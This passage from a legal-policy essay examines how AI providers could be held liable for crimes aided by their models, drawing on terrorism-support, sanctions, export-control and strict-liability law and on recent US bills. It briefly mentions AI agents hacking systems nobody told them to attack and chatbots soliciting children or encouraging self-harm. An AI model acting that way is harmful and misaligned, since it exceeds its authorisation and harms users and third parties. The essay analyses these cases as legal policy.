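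A rule that makes a provider liable for continuing to serve a customer after specific notice of wrongdoing is easier to follow. It also weakens the incentive not to look, because the information comes from outside and the company can avoid it only by not reading the notices. But notices can be false or careless. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a large sample of automated copyright notices in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016) and found that nearly a third were of questionable validity. An AI provider should therefore have to act only on notices that contain evidence, such as the messages themselves, and should have time to check them.

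Notice works less well for AI than for online hosting in one important respect. A jeweller can see a counterfeit ring on eBay and report the listing, but someone who receives a fraudulent email usually cannot tell which model wrote it, or whether any model did. Useful notices would mostly come from banks, other technology companies and the police.

Negligence and regulation avoid the argument about accomplices because they depend on whether the provider took proper care. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argued that lawsuits work better when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does, while regulation works better when companies could escape suit or could not pay for the harm. AI providers fit both descriptions, which favours using lawsuits and regulation together. Providers know more about their models than any government, but victims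 of fraud may never learn which provider to sue, and a start-up could not pay the damages for a massacre. Negligence and regulation cannot fully replace complicity, because knowingly helping with a massacre is worse than breaking a monitoring rule.

### Rules that already require less than purpose

American law already drops the purpose requirement for some customers. Since 1996 it has been a crime to knowingly provide "material support" to a group the government has designated a foreign terrorist organisation. The supplier must know that the group is designated or that it engages in terrorism, but need not intend to support any attack. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies as a result. Support includes almost any service, with exceptions for medicine and religious materials.

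In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), American activists wanted to teach two designated terrorist groups, one Kurdish and one Tamil, to use international law peacefully and petition the United Nations. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the government could prohibit this. The majority reasoned that peaceful help can free a group's resources for violence and make the group look more legitimate. An API seller that knew an account belonged to such a group could therefore commit a crime by translating its press releases, even if the text was harmless.

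The rule is easier to follow than a general knowledge standard because the government publishes the list of designated groups. It is also much harsher, since a supplier can be liable without knowing of any particular wrong. During the 2011 famine in Somalia, aid groups limited their work in areas held by al-Shabaab, a designated group, partly because they feared prosecution. Extending such a rule to every customer with a criminal record would similarly harm lawful users.

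Sanctions law can require even less, since the US Treasury can fine a company that deals with a sanctioned person without knowing it, though a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay the Treasury about $3 million over software and services that had reached sanctioned customers, many of them in Russia and Crimea. Microsoft had sold some of these products through resellers and lacked complete information about the final customers. AI providers that sell to integrators often lack it too. The Treasury normally halves the starting penalty for a company that reports its own violation, which gives companies a reason to look for violations.

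American export controls come closest to solving the problem of deliberate ignorance. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, which the authorities can infer when someone consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning more. Under official guidance, exporters should not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product. The guidance also lists red flags, such as a product that does not fit the buyer's business or a customer who declines routine installation and training. An exporter who sees a red flag must inquire, but one who sees none has no general duty to do so. An AI provider could apply the same rule to its business customers without reading everyone's conversations.

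The office of Rep. Lieu of California says the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. Such a restriction depends on the product more than on anyone's state of mind. European Union rules are more useful for the police ministry's case. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, an exporter of surveillance technology must notify the authorities before the sale if its own checks make it aware that the customer intends to use the item for internal repression or serious human rights violations, even if the item isn't on a control list. The authorities then decide whether the export needs a licence, and nobody has to prove that the exporter wanted the repression.

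### Florida's proposal and other bills

On 8 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI systems participate in crimes. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that the proposal would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes such a system, including companies with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. The penalties would include fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of the company's activity in Florida. Legislators are unlikely to consider it before March.

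The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) notes that Uthmeier's office did not publish the bill's full wording or specify what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove. If the bill required purpose, it would add little to the existing law on accessories. If it required knowledge, it would cover the manager who kept the fraud ring's account open, but probably not the company whose chatbot answered the gunman's questions without anyone there reading them. If it required no guilty mind, it could cover both, along with a website that hosts copies of an open-weight model. American courts often require proof of a guilty mind even when a serious criminal statute doesn't mention one, as the Supreme Court did in *Elonis v. United States* (2015), a case about threats on Facebook.

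Uthmeier argues that a company whose product guides someone through a crime is not a bystander. This fairly describes how useful the product was, but it does not show what anyone at the company knew. The proposal would avoid this problem by treating the chatbot as a participant and holding the company responsible for the chatbot's conduct. Suspension would also affect the company's lawful users in Florida, so a legislature that wanted to protect them would suspend only companies that knew what they were helping with.

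A bill from US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Before introducing it, Hawley said that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, Roll Call reports. Supporters argue that liability would give AI companies more incentive to prevent attacks (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Because the developer's recklessness would concern its own design, prosecutors would not have to connect an employee with a particular attack. This standard makes more sense than complicity when an agent breaks into a system nobody told it to attack.

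An earlier bill led by Hawley would punish companies whose chatbots solicit sexually explicit conversations with children or encourage them to harm themselves or others (Roll Call (2025)). It would apply to companies that know of the risk or recklessly disregard it. Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482*, a bill on companion chatbots, would similarly impose liability for knowing or reckless violations. Both bills concern what a chatbot does to its user, so they would give little help to someone whom a user defrauds or attacks.

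Other proposals would require only negligence, or no fault. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care (Reason, *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, 2025). According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, it would also allow claims over defective design and failure to warn, and both private plaintiffs and attorneys general could sue. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan circulated a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

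New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would go further, because a chatbot provider could be liable for a user's injury even if it had taken all reasonable care, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). The bill was still in committee in mid-November. The provider's duty would be to users, so the bill would help someone a chatbot misled about medicine more than the woman who lost her savings to the ring, unless she had used the chatbot herself.

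The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, supports strict liability for the companies that build the most capable models. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory, and compares frontier AI development to storing explosives. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into a store of explosives and set off a blast to hide the theft, damaging buildings miles away. The Alaska Supreme Court held the owner strictly liable, even though the thieves had acted deliberately, because such a theft was foreseeable. A court that treated a powerful model the same way could order the developer to pay for a user's crime without asking what anyone at the company knew or wanted. But a store of explosives has few uses and can be guarded, whereas a model may have millions of lawful users,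 who would end up paying for the developer's insurance.
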